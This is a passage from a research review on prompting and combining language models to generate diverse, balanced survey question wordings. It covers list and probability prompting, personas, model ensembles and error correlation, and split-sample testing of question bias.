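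In experiments, raising the temperature has produced only small or erratic gains in the variety of ideas. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 value-laden questions from real chatbot users to seven models, extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and measured how far apart they were in meaning. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made a negligible difference. In the conversations between models studied in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a temperature of 2 produced broken language and, for some models, unusually little variety of meaning between runs. Poems are a partial exception, since higher temperatures generally made them more varied in meaning but somewhat lower in quality.

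### Asking for many wordings in one reply

A model is less likely to repeat itself when a designer asks for twenty wordings in one reply than when the designer sends the same request twenty times. Within one reply, the model writes each wording after reading the earlier ones, and repetitive lists are improbable. With separate requests, it writes each draft without seeing the others, so it can produce the most probable framing every time.

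Zhang and colleagues, who identified raters' bias towards familiar text, compared these two kinds of request on poems, stories and jokes. They collected 30 texts per topic, either one at a time or in lists of five. The table gives average diversity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 100, with people's ratings of diversity, from 1 to 4, in brackets. The last column shows a third method, in which the model also states a probability for each item.

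| Task | One at a time | Lists of five | Lists of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Asking for lists nearly doubled the diversity of jokes, and people noticed the difference. For stories, the automatic diversity score rose by a third, but people saw almost no change.

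Listing probably helps because tuned models can describe a range of answers better than they can draw from it. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), Jang and colleagues found that tuned models asked for a random draw keep giving one answer, yet correctly describe the distribution they were meant to draw from. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model with this problem gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, and the paper includes a corrective prompt that reports the failure to the model.

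A list can still be narrow. In theory, a model that has collapsed completely will return the same list every time, so asking for another twenty wordings may add nothing. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the list from 1 to 20 poems, diversity rose but quality fell.

### Asking for probabilities as well

The third method in the table is verbalized sampling. The designer asks the model for, say, five wordings "with their corresponding probabilities". To get rarer wordings, the designer can also ask that each probability be below a threshold such as 0.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds gave more varied poems, stories and jokes.

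Zhang and colleagues argue that asking a model for one joke returns the most typical joke, asking for a list returns items with equal weight, and asking for a distribution can return something close to what the base model learned. They tested this by asking models to name a US state and measuring how far each model's answers were from a large collection of web text, used as a stand-in for the training data (0 is a perfect match). GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 when asked for one state at a time, 0.44 when asked for a plain list, and 0.14 when asked for a list with probabilities.

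Another test measured one open model's diversity at successive stages of its training. With ordinary requests, the diversity score fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after preference tuning with DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score after DPO was about 15, two thirds of the base model's level.

When diversity is measured automatically, most of the gain over single requests in the table comes from the list rather than the probabilities: 66% for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. In people's ratings, most of the gain for poems and stories comes from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers in up to 100 attempts when asked for a full list, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4%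 and 93.8%. The probabilities therefore helped only the smaller model on these questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained more from them in creative writing. Together, these results favour asking for a list first, with probabilities as an optional addition to test on the model in use.

At best, the stated probabilities reflect how common a framing is in the training text, not public opinion. Base models already lean left, so verbalized sampling could restore that slant along with much of the lost diversity.

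### Asking for answers with different values

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) needed sets of answers that would offer a choice to people with different values. They used two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which stress physical and economic security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

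The researchers first showed that people differ on both dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. They gave 15,000 people in five countries everyday chatbot requests with a choice of answers, some written to represent one end of a dimension. In every country, a substantial share of people favoured each combination of values. The 21 models they tested almost always expressed secular-rational and self-expression values when answering in English. When the researchers took four separate answers from the same model, only 15% of these sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no consistent effect.

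To remedy this, the researchers had the model write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither. They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of over 233,000 comparisons.

In Yao's study, an instruction to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, perhaps because the models wrote each answer separately. A model asked for diversity in a single answer will probably mention several views in it, and do the same in the next one. When it writes four answers together, each can take a different view. A designer should therefore ask for a set of wordings that differ from one another, because repeatedly asking for one wording that reflects many perspectives may produce the same balanced clause each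 time.

The 60% figure also means that 40% of the four-answer sets still contained no traditional answer. The standard was lenient, because a GPT-4o judge compared each answer with a balanced one, and an answer counted as traditional if it was closer than the balanced one to the traditional end.

### Naming the considerations first

To get wordings that draw on different considerations, a designer can list the considerations, or have the model list them, and request one wording for each. *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023) asked models for as many opinions as possible on a statement, each with a stance, reasons and a few "criteria", such as teamwork or risk. The prompt included one worked example with ten opinions.

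Asking for criteria increased variety most in weaker models. On claims from an online debate forum, the average distance in meaning between Mixtral's reasons rose from 0.135 to 0.191, while GPT-4's rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Without the worked example, GPT-4's reasons were less varied when it was asked for criteria (0.241) than when it was asked for opinions alone (0.267), so the example made more difference to GPT-4 than the criteria did. Five examples gave less variety than one, probably because the models copied them more closely.

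Hayati and colleagues also tested when a model stops producing new ideas. When they asked GPT-4 for up to 20 opinions on a social norm, it typically produced about eight distinct criteria for agreeing and seven for disagreeing. Later opinions mostly restated earlier ideas.

The other option is to take the considerations from people and leave only the wording to the model. The table below does this for the crime-reporting question. The first four considerations are the ends of the World Values Survey dimensions. The last two are among the criteria that crowd-workers in the study by Hayati and colleagues used most when they disagreed with social norms. The openings are illustrations, and the same question follows each: "Should an AI assistant report a user it suspects of planning a crime?"

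| Consideration | Illustrative opening | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A shopkeeper who has been robbed twice may not be able to afford a third robbery. | Reporting |
| Autonomy | Many people explore angry thoughts in private and never act on them. | Not reporting |
| Religion and tradition | Many religions teach that anyone who knows of a planned wrong should try to prevent it. | Reporting |
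| Reason and evidence | Few users plan crimes, so even a fairly accurate system could flag more innocent people than guilty ones. | Not reporting |
| Personal growth | A teenager who talks about hurting someone may need help more than a police record. | Not reporting |
| Cultural norms | Some governments treat peaceful protest as a crime. | Not reporting |

A plain request would probably produce openings like the first two, because the topic suggests safety and privacy. The religious opening is the most likely to be missing, since models rarely expressed traditional values unprompted. The teenager might be missing too. Personal growth was people's most common criterion for disagreeing, but of the three models Hayati and colleagues compared with them, only Llama 3 gave it similar importance. These are predictions from other tasks, and a designer could check them by sending the plain request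 and counting how often each kind of opening appears.

The six openings make a wider set than framings A and B, but a less balanced one. A and B favour one side each, whereas four of the six openings favour not reporting. Nothing in the procedure keeps the two sides equal as considerations are added. The same consideration can also support either side. The religious opening, for example, could instead favour not reporting by saying that Catholic priests must keep confessions secret, even confessions of serious crimes. If the designer wrote one opening for each side of every consideration, there would be twelve openings, six on each side. Even then, one side's openings could be more persuasive than the other's.

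### Writing as somebody else

A designer can also tell the model to write as a particular person. Yao tested this with 20 personas at four levels of detail. At the simplest level, the prompt named only an occupation, as in "You are an elementary school teacher." This produced most of the available gain in diversity on most models, and 2.5 times the gain from the best of the low-effort alternatives, which included the higher temperature. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently help, and reduced diversity on three of the seven models.

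With the most detailed personas, the models expressed about 40% fewer opinions than with no persona, but in six of the seven models those opinions fell into significantly more distinct categories after Yao adjusted for the number of opinions. An elementary school teacher, for example, has reasons to think about teenagers who make violent jokes, which may be why giving the persona a job works so well. A designer can also easily list twenty occupations.

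Models can give similar answers even when assigned detailed, different personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including political ideology, and had them judge 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. Ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. In Qwen3-4B, the model whose answers varied least, all 1,144 personas gave the same answer to 17 of the scenarios. The study had no human comparison for the scenarios, but it did for a personality test. On that test, increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely brought the models closer to the human range.

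The result on ideology is weaker than it looks, because Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the ethical scenarios to compare with the models' answers. Ideology may also explain little about how people answer them. Still, a designer who asks a model for one wording from a "conservative" and one from a "liberal" can't assume that the two will differ.

Personas tend to differ too much when the subject is politics. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from the answers of real participants in a 2020 American election survey and asked each persona how warmly it felt towards the two parties. The gap in warmth between the parties was 15 points larger for the personas than for the participants. The personas also credited their own party with nearly every good trait and the other party with nearly every bad one.

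Removing statements such as "You love Democrats" reduced the gap in warmth to the level found in the survey but left the judgements of character unchanged. Those judgements softened only when the researchers also removed the statement of party membership, which made the gap in warmth smaller than in the survey. No version of the prompt matched people on every measure, and adding a love or hatred of soccer did not make the personas less partisan.

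The exaggeration extends to style. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that models imitating political users of social media wrote hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10–15 times as often as the real users did. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, found that GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalised groups were highly prone to caricature. Michailidis and colleagues cite evidence that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. If that holds for survey wordings, using equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing personas would still make the right look less reasonable.

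A persona based on an occupation or a specific experience is therefore safer for writing framings than one based on a party label. For example, a prompt could describe someone whose brother was wrongly arrested, without saying how that person votes.

### Can a model supply the views it leaves out?

All these methods except the human-sourced list rely on the model to generate the missing views. That works only if its training text contains those views and it can reproduce them as their holders would state them.

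There is good evidence that models can produce much of what they omit by default. In the Meta study, traditional values appeared four times as often after one sentence was added to the prompt, even though that sentence didn't name them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that models have learned a variety of values but express only some of them by default.

The coverage is still incomplete, though, and the model's output doesn't show which considerations are missing. In the comparison with crowd-workers, GPT-4 named about eight distinct criteria for each side of a statement, while the workers' combined answers contained between nine and eleven. Of GPT-4's most frequent criteria, 46% matched the workers' for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones. The true overlap may be lower, because GPT-4 extracted the criteria from the workers' answers. The workers were also disproportionately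 white and college-educated, so other people might have raised considerations that neither they nor the model did. Hayati and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the models' opinions with opinion in the wider world.

Stating a view as its holders would is harder to test. When people checked a sample of the opinions for Hayati and colleagues, over 99% fitted the statement and took the stance the model had given them. But an opinion can be on the right side and still be one that nobody on that side would put that way. Models also tend to hedge when they write against their defaults, and one-sided training can make them less forceful on the other side. Take two invented openings for someone who objects to reporting:

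> Big Tech elites want to spy on real Americans. Should an AI assistant report a user it suspects of planning a crime?

> Your phone company does not listen to your calls for the police. Should an AI assistant report a user it suspects of planning a crime?

Both oppose reporting, so a stance check would pass both. The first resembles the caricatures that political personas produce, and could put off even respondents who share the objection. The second gives those respondents a reason they might use themselves.

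People who hold a view can provide both the consideration and the wording, and a designer may need only a few such people. Hayati and colleagues found that one person usually named fewer distinct criteria than GPT-4, but two people together often matched or exceeded it.

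## Do several models together give a fairer set than one?

A designer might hope that an ensemble, meaning several different models used together, will raise more considerations than one model, just as two people often name more than one person does. If five chatbots each write twenty wordings of the crime-reporting question, averaging across them may cancel some of their slants, and the pooled set may include considerations that some of the models missed. Both gains depend on how much the models differ.

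### What averaging can cancel

Suppose that a model's slant on an issue is the sum of a lean $b$, which all models have on every issue, and an error that varies from issue to issue with variance $\sigma^2$. If any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average error of $n$ models has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Five models with independent errors ($\rho = 0$) cut the typical error by 55%. With $\rho = 0.6$ they cut it by only 18%. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives the number of independent models that would do as well:

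$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five models with $\rho = 0.6$ are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that number above $1/0.6$, or about 1.7. Adding models does not reduce their common lean $b$, just as adding human question writers does not reduce the bias they share.

### What pooling can add

Pooling can help even when averaging doesn't, because a framing has to appear only once for the designer to use it. In the earlier calculation for preference tuning, a batch of twenty drafts had a 71% chance of leaving out the privacy framing. The chance that five independent batches all leave it out is $0.71^5$, or 18%. If the omission is only bad luck in sampling, though, five batches from one model work just as well as one batch from each of five models.

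Using different models matters when asking the same model again doesn't fill its gaps. Suppose each model never writes 71% of the framings that people would think of. Five models with unrelated gaps would together miss 18% of those framings, while five with identical gaps would still miss 71%. Real models are probably in between. If every model misses the same half of all framings, and each independently misses 42% of the rest, five models together miss 51%, nearly all of it the half that every model misses.

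A bigger pool also contains more framings that nobody supports. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage, the share of people's viewpoints that a model expresses, with validity, the share of the model's viewpoints that people support. Suppose people raise ten considerations and one model lists eight, six of which match. Its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. If a pool of models lists twenty and eight match, coverage rises to 80% but validity falls to 40%, and the designer must discard or defend the other twelve.

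### How alike are the models?

Studies of models' mistakes have a clearer baseline than the similarity scores in the Artificial Hivemind dispute, because researchers can calculate how often unrelated models would make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since a tempting wrong answer would attract people too. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted a job, and compared the models' ratings with ratings of their own. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, 20 models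 would be worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure is probably too low, because any quirk in the researchers' ratings counts as an error that every model shares.

The more accurate models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even when the models came from different companies. A designer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than they expect.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers to the same items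 were worth 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

Choosing one model per family did not help. The seven best were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between this panel and a panel of independent judges, even when the method could use the correct answers to set the weights.

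In these tasks, models choose an answer, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ when they write freely. Nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for the slant of survey questions. The figures are still a reason to doubt that five chatbots provide anything close to five independent opinions.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that is closer to pooling. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. The gap is large, though some of the applicants without interviews were presumably a poor fit for the job, just as some framings deserve to be left out.

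*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) is the most direct test of pooling. In it, five open models suggested uses for everyday objects, listed unrelated words and wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. A human response counted as covered if at least one model output was close to it in meaning. At a temperature of 1, a single model covered 50–55% of the human responses on average, depending on the task, while an equally large sample from other people covered about 89%. Each added model covered few responses that the earlier ones had missed. All five together still covered less than the human sample, even though they gave five times as many responses.

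The models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses. In the fan fiction, the passages they missed were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books or to use fragmentary prose. The models were fairly small, and embeddings are a rough guide to ideas, so newer models might do better. But a designer would most want an ensemble to supply unusual considerations, such as the novelist's false alarm.

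### Do models from other countries add viewpoints?

Models from different countries seem most likely to differ. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared two American and two Chinese models on 60 issues from the news, half about the United States and half about China. They put the issues into 100 of the IssueBench writing requests, in English and in Chinese. The table shows how often the texts on China-related issues were mostly or wholly favourable, and how often they were mostly or wholly critical.

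| Model | English: favourable | English: critical | Chinese: favourable | Chinese: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11% | 33% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 12% | 40% | 22% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16% | 34% | 38% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 13% | 27% | 39% | 11% |

In English, DeepSeek was as critical as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was favourable almost twice as often in Chinese as DeepSeek was in English. A designer who adds a Chinese model but keeps prompting in English may therefore gain little. Over all 60 issues, the average divergence was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin, on the scale from 0 to 1 used for IssueBench. The country of origin mattered more on some American issues, such as economic policy. These are older models, and the study can't separate the effect of a developer's country from that of the training data and methods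 the developer used.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) covered 19 models and six languages. Each model described 3,991 political figures, then rated in a new conversation how favourable each description was. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the differences could come from the ratings.

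Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. A designer couldn't rely on that contrast today, because the newer Grok in the *Washington Post*'s test leaned left on many topics.

Both studies measured how favourable a text was, which doesn't show whether a foreign model raises considerations that the others lack. Much of the difference seems to come from a foreign model having different defaults, especially on topics where governments disagree. That fits with IssueBench, which found the largest gaps between models on Chinese politics, and with Barmettler, who found that a model's country did not predict its answers to the Swiss questionnaire. A foreign model will probably add little on a question about AI assistants and crime, but prompting in several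 languages is easy enough to try.

Buyl and colleagues doubt that neutrality can be defined and think open differences between models are healthy for democracy. Their argument supports using several models together, but it assumes that the public encounters those models. A survey respondent usually reads one wording, so the variety helps only if the designer shows different wordings to different people and reports the results for each wording.

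### Letting the models talk to one another

Some ensembles have the models read each other's answers and revise their own. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains how this can turn a slight lean into near-unanimity, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let $m_k$ be the balance of opinion in round $k$, from −1 if all choose one option to +1 if all choose the other. Then

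$$m_{k+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{J\,m_k + h}{T}\right),$$

where $h$ is each model's own lean, $J$ is its tendency to conform and $T$ is the amount of randomness, which depends on the sampling temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

With a small lean of $h = 0.05$ and $T = 1$, about 52.5% of the models choose the favoured option when they first answer independently. If $J = 2$, the share rises to 57% in the second round, 81% in the fourth and 97% in the sixth. If $J = 0.5$, which is below the tipping point of $J = T$, the share never goes above 55%.

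In Okawa's experiments, groups of models recommended investments or judged other models' answers. At low temperatures, they settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds. Mixing models helped somewhat. On a task with no right answer, trios of identical models ended between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the bias the researcher introduced, while trios of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. These tasks all involved choosing between fixed options or similar decisions, so the numbers don't apply to drafting questions. But a designer loses nothing by collecting every model's drafts before any model sees another's.

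Discussion can also bring out more views if the participants start with different material. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built agents to represent 138 Swiss lawmakers from their votes, speeches and other records. For each of 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote, the agents for one party stated their positions, and another model wrote statements meant to speak for the whole party. The agents rated and criticised the statements over five rounds. A statement counted as covering a faction of the party if the faction's agents rated it at least 3.75 out of 5 on average.

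After five rounds, the statements covered more factions than the party's own press release on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats, 9 of 12 for the Greens and 9 of 10 each for the centrist Die Mitte and the liberal FDP. The figures were lower for the right-wing Swiss People's Party (7 of 11) and the socially conservative Evangelical People's Party (3 of 7). When the researcher instead used the lawmakers' speeches to judge the statements, the FDP's result also fell, to 3 of 7.

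The comparison favours the model's statements, because the model revised them to get higher ratings from the agents that then judged them, while press releases also have to persuade voters. The agents also represented some parties better than others. Their ratings of press releases correlated at 0.68 with ratings based on lawmakers' speeches for the Social Democrats, but at only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. An ensemble of such agents could therefore appear to include the right while representing it poorly.

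All the lawmaker agents ran on the same language model, so their variety came from the records, not from different developers. A designer may find it more useful to give one model several people's actual arguments than to give several models the same short request. The outputs would have to stay separate, though, because a statement that every faction can accept may hide the disagreement that a set of framings is supposed to show.

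### Models tuned on different communities

Another way to make the members differ is to train them on different text. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) made six versions of a small open model, three tuned on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news respectively, and three on social media posts from the same groups. Each version comments on a request, and a larger model combines the comments. This increased the share of relevant values covered in the answers by an average of 68.5%, as measured by an automatic classifier. Human judges also preferred the results to those from a model that was only told to reflect diverse values, which often produced a stock "on one hand, on the other" answer.

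A designer would do better to keep the six comments than the summary, because the larger model can drop or soften what the small ones contributed. The choice of communities also limits the range. Six versions divided by political side may give partisan arguments about policing but leave out a priest's view of confession or a parent's view of teenage jokes. A designer can add a version for a missing community, but someone has to notice that it is missing and find enough of its writing.

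A single model may be enough to produce a fair set of framings. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained one small model to give many distinct perspectives in a single answer. It scored 37% higher on an automatic benchmark than an OpenAI model almost seven times its size.

### Base models as members

The ensemble can also include a base model, which hasn't gone through the tuning that narrows the others. To keep the base model's variety without its lower quality, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) presents a method in which a base model and its tuned version each write some of the words in a text. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) recommends this over retraining because users can adjust the amount of diversity.

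In *Modular Pluralism*, base models came closer than tuned models to the target on moral dilemmas with no clear answer. The target was an even split between two actions, and tuned models were too sure of one. On clear-cut cases, tuned models came closer. Contested value questions are more like the unclear dilemmas, so a base model might help with them. But base models were worse at combining the communities' comments, which requires following instructions.

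For survey questions, a base model is therefore more useful for drafting than for editing. The designer could give it some varied human-written questions to continue, then discard the many unusable results by hand. Having a tuned model polish the remaining questions would risk shifting their stance. A base model is also not an independent check on slant, because it leans the same way as tuned models, but less strongly.

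### Choosing the members and their weights

Suppose three models write safety framings in 90%, 80% and 20% of their drafts. Taking equal numbers of drafts from each gives a set with 63% safety framings. To get an even set, the designer would have to take 54% of the drafts from the third model and split the rest equally between the other two. In both cases the balance depends on which models the designer chose and how many drafts came from each, so using several models does not by itself make the set neutral.

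Equal weights can also count the same defaults twice when two models share them. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated connection.

*Modular Pluralism* suggests basing the weights on the population, for example the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. That makes sense for predicting the public's answers. But weighting framings this way pushes respondents towards the majority's view, which is also the drawback of using public opinion as the standard of neutrality.

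The designer can avoid weighting models by deciding how many wordings each side and each consideration should get, then filling those places with the best drafts from any model. This puts the political choice in a list that other people can read and dispute. The designer can also easily see which places have no usable draft from any model and ask a person to write those.

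## How can a set of generated questions be tested before use?

A designer who has collected wordings for each side may still have missed an important consideration or given one side more persuasive openings. To check for these problems, the designer can compare the set of questions with reasons people give in their own words, have readers rate it, and try it on random groups of respondents. These tests work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the questions.

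### Compare the set with people's own reasons

The designer first asks people on each side of the issue for their reasons, before showing them any draft questions, because people who see suggestions tend to write about the suggested topics. Sixty people per side is a reasonable start. If one person in twenty would mention a consideration, the chance that all sixty leave it out is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. If only one in a hundred would mention it, the chance is 55%. For the crime-reporting question, the designer should therefore also approach people with unusual experience, such as novelists and protesters.

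Two people then independently mark which considerations each wording raises. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends removing paraphrases, so that two versions of one position don't count as two, and checking rare views separately, because a good overall score can hide their absence. The result also depends on who supplied the reasons and who judged them relevant, so the designer should publish the list. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) objects that existing coverage studies don't discuss which topics are missing. A designer needs to know this more than the percentage covered, because a set with 90% coverage could still omit every religious argument.

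Researchers have automated parts of this check. Yang and colleagues describe PluralEval, which extracts individual opinions from crowd discussions, groups similar ones, and has a model judge which groups an answer expresses. Fu and colleagues used OP-Bench, in which a model estimates on a five-point scale how well an answer represents each person who gave an opinion. They point out that this method often scores an answer with one stance higher than an answer that presents several. This matters less for a set of separate framings if the designer counts people as represented when at least one framing gives their reason.

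### Ask readers on both sides

A set of questions can include a consideration but word it badly. To check for this, readers with different politics should rate which answer each wording favours, and readers who hold the view a wording expresses should say whether they would give that reason themselves. The second check should catch caricatures, such as the earlier opening about Big Tech elites spying on real Americans.

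The designer should check whether the openings for reporting, taken together, seem as strong and as fair to their own side as the openings against it. The designer shouldn't discard a wording just because readers find it one-sided, since framings A and B are one-sided on purpose.

Slant and range need separate scores. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks neutral because all its output is centrist, but covers neither side's position. The two scores can also conflict. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* notes that adding one group's perspective to an answer always improves a score that measures only coverage, but may lower another group's approval.

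Ratings can reveal only the slant that readers notice, so the designer also has to measure how each wording moves people's answers.

### Try the wordings on random groups

A split-sample test measures the relative question bias between two wordings. Suppose 50% would say yes under one wording and 55% under another. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of respondents needed for each wording is then about

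$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Larger differences need far fewer people:

| Share saying yes under each wording | Difference | Respondents per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | about 385 |
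| 40% and 60% | 20 points | about 95 |
| 45% and 85% | 40 points | about 20 |

The last row has the figures from Sniderman and Theriault's experiment on the hate group's rally. A small pilot would have revealed that effect, but detecting a 5-point difference between two wordings takes more than 3,000 people. Testing twelve wordings this way would take nearly 19,000. It would also produce 66 pairwise comparisons, about three of which would look significant even if all the wordings had the same effect.

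Pooling the wordings reduces the number of respondents needed. One group reads the question with no opening, a second reads it with one of six openings that favor reporting, and a third reads it with one of six that oppose it. With 1,560 people in each group, or 4,680 in total, the designer can detect a 5-point effect of either side's openings as a whole.

Suppose 55% say yes to the bare question, 65% after openings that favour reporting and 50% after openings against it. The openings in favour moved answers twice as far as those against, and the two sets average 57.5%, which is 2.5 points above the bare question. The bare question isn't neutral, but it gives both sides a common starting point. Detecting that 2.5-point imbalance reliably would take about 4,600 people in each group, which few organisations can afford for one issue. A designer with less money can still find openings with very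 large effects, and can combine results from several issues to see whether the openings for one political side are regularly stronger.

### Compare model-written and human-written sets

The same method could test whether a model's defaults replace the designer's biases. Designers with varied politics would each write their own unaided wordings for the same issue, then ask a model for wordings, and then edit some of the model's drafts. This would produce a human-written set, a model-written set and a mixed set. Each respondent would read one randomly chosen wording from one set.

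The difference between the sets' average answers would show how much using the model shifts the results but not which set is fairer, so the experiment also needs the coverage check and the readers' ratings.

The variation among designers would show whether the model replaces their biases. If it does, wordings the model writes for different designers should draw similar answers, even where the designers' own wordings did not. Suppose that, after allowing for sampling error, the average answer typically varies by 10 points between designers who write unaided, and by 4 points between the same designers when the model writes. The model has then kept about 40% of their differences, and this share is the weight $m$ in the earlier rule for mixtures.

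Such an experiment needs many wordings as well as many respondents, because a few unusual wordings could make a whole set look slanted. Let $\tau$ be the typical variation between wordings by the same kind of writer, $K$ the number of wordings in each set, $n$ the number of respondents per set, and $v$ the variance of the answers to a single wording. The difference between two sets' averages then has the variance

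$$\frac{2\tau^2}{K}+\frac{2v}{n}.$$

If $\tau$, the standard deviation between wordings, is 10 points, detecting a 5-point difference requires at least 63 wordings per set, however many people answer them. With 100 wordings per set, it requires about 4,000 respondents per set, or 40 for each wording. The wordings would have to come from many designers, because those written by one person would probably all reflect that person's views.

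Comparing how the questions look is no substitute for comparing the answers they draw. In a 2023 study described by Rothschild and colleagues, Hernandez and Nie trained an early version of ChatGPT on about 3,300 personality-test items and had it generate over a million more. Human reviewers could not reliably tell the model's items from human ones. Framings A and B could both pass as human-written and still draw different answers.

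### Can a model do the checking?

A model can review a question in under a minute. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could replace slower checks, using QAS-99, a standard checklist of 27 yes/no questions about a draft, such as whether it contains vague terms or asks two things at once. GPT-4 applied the checklist to 118 questions written by master's students. The students had reviewed their own drafts, and an expert with more than 20 years' experience reviewed them all.

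| Measure, all 118 questions | GPT-4 | Students | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged per question | 3.5 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Share of the expert's flags also made | 22% | 37% | – |
| Same decision as the expert | 63% | 64% | – |

GPT-4 agreed with the expert about as often as the students did, but only because most of the possible problems were absent, so GPT-4 and the expert both usually left the box unticked. GPT-4 was especially poor at noticing sensitive wording and questions that imply a socially acceptable answer.

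The expert is an imperfect standard. On a subset of 30 questions, a second expert flagged only 7.3 problems per question, not many more than the 6.1 that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged. In the group of problems that includes social pressure and sensitive wording, Claude caught 62% of the problems the first expert flagged, while GPT-4 caught 21%. Claude also flagged more problems than GPT-4 that the first expert had not flagged. Results for GPT-4 therefore understate what current models can do.

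In *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, Metheney and Yehle found the opposite error. For each of their 262 questions, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in late 2023 to list up to five features that could lead respondents to interpret it differently. They sorted the replies into categories and compared them with one author's review. The models and the author agreed about 80% of the time. In about 15% of cases only the models raised the problem, and in about 5% only the author did.

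The prompts probably explain much of the contrast. A model that has to list features will find some, and the off-topic remarks tended to come near the end of the five, as if it were filling the remaining slots. A designer should allow a model reviewer to report no problems, and shouldn't treat the number of flags as a measure of quality.

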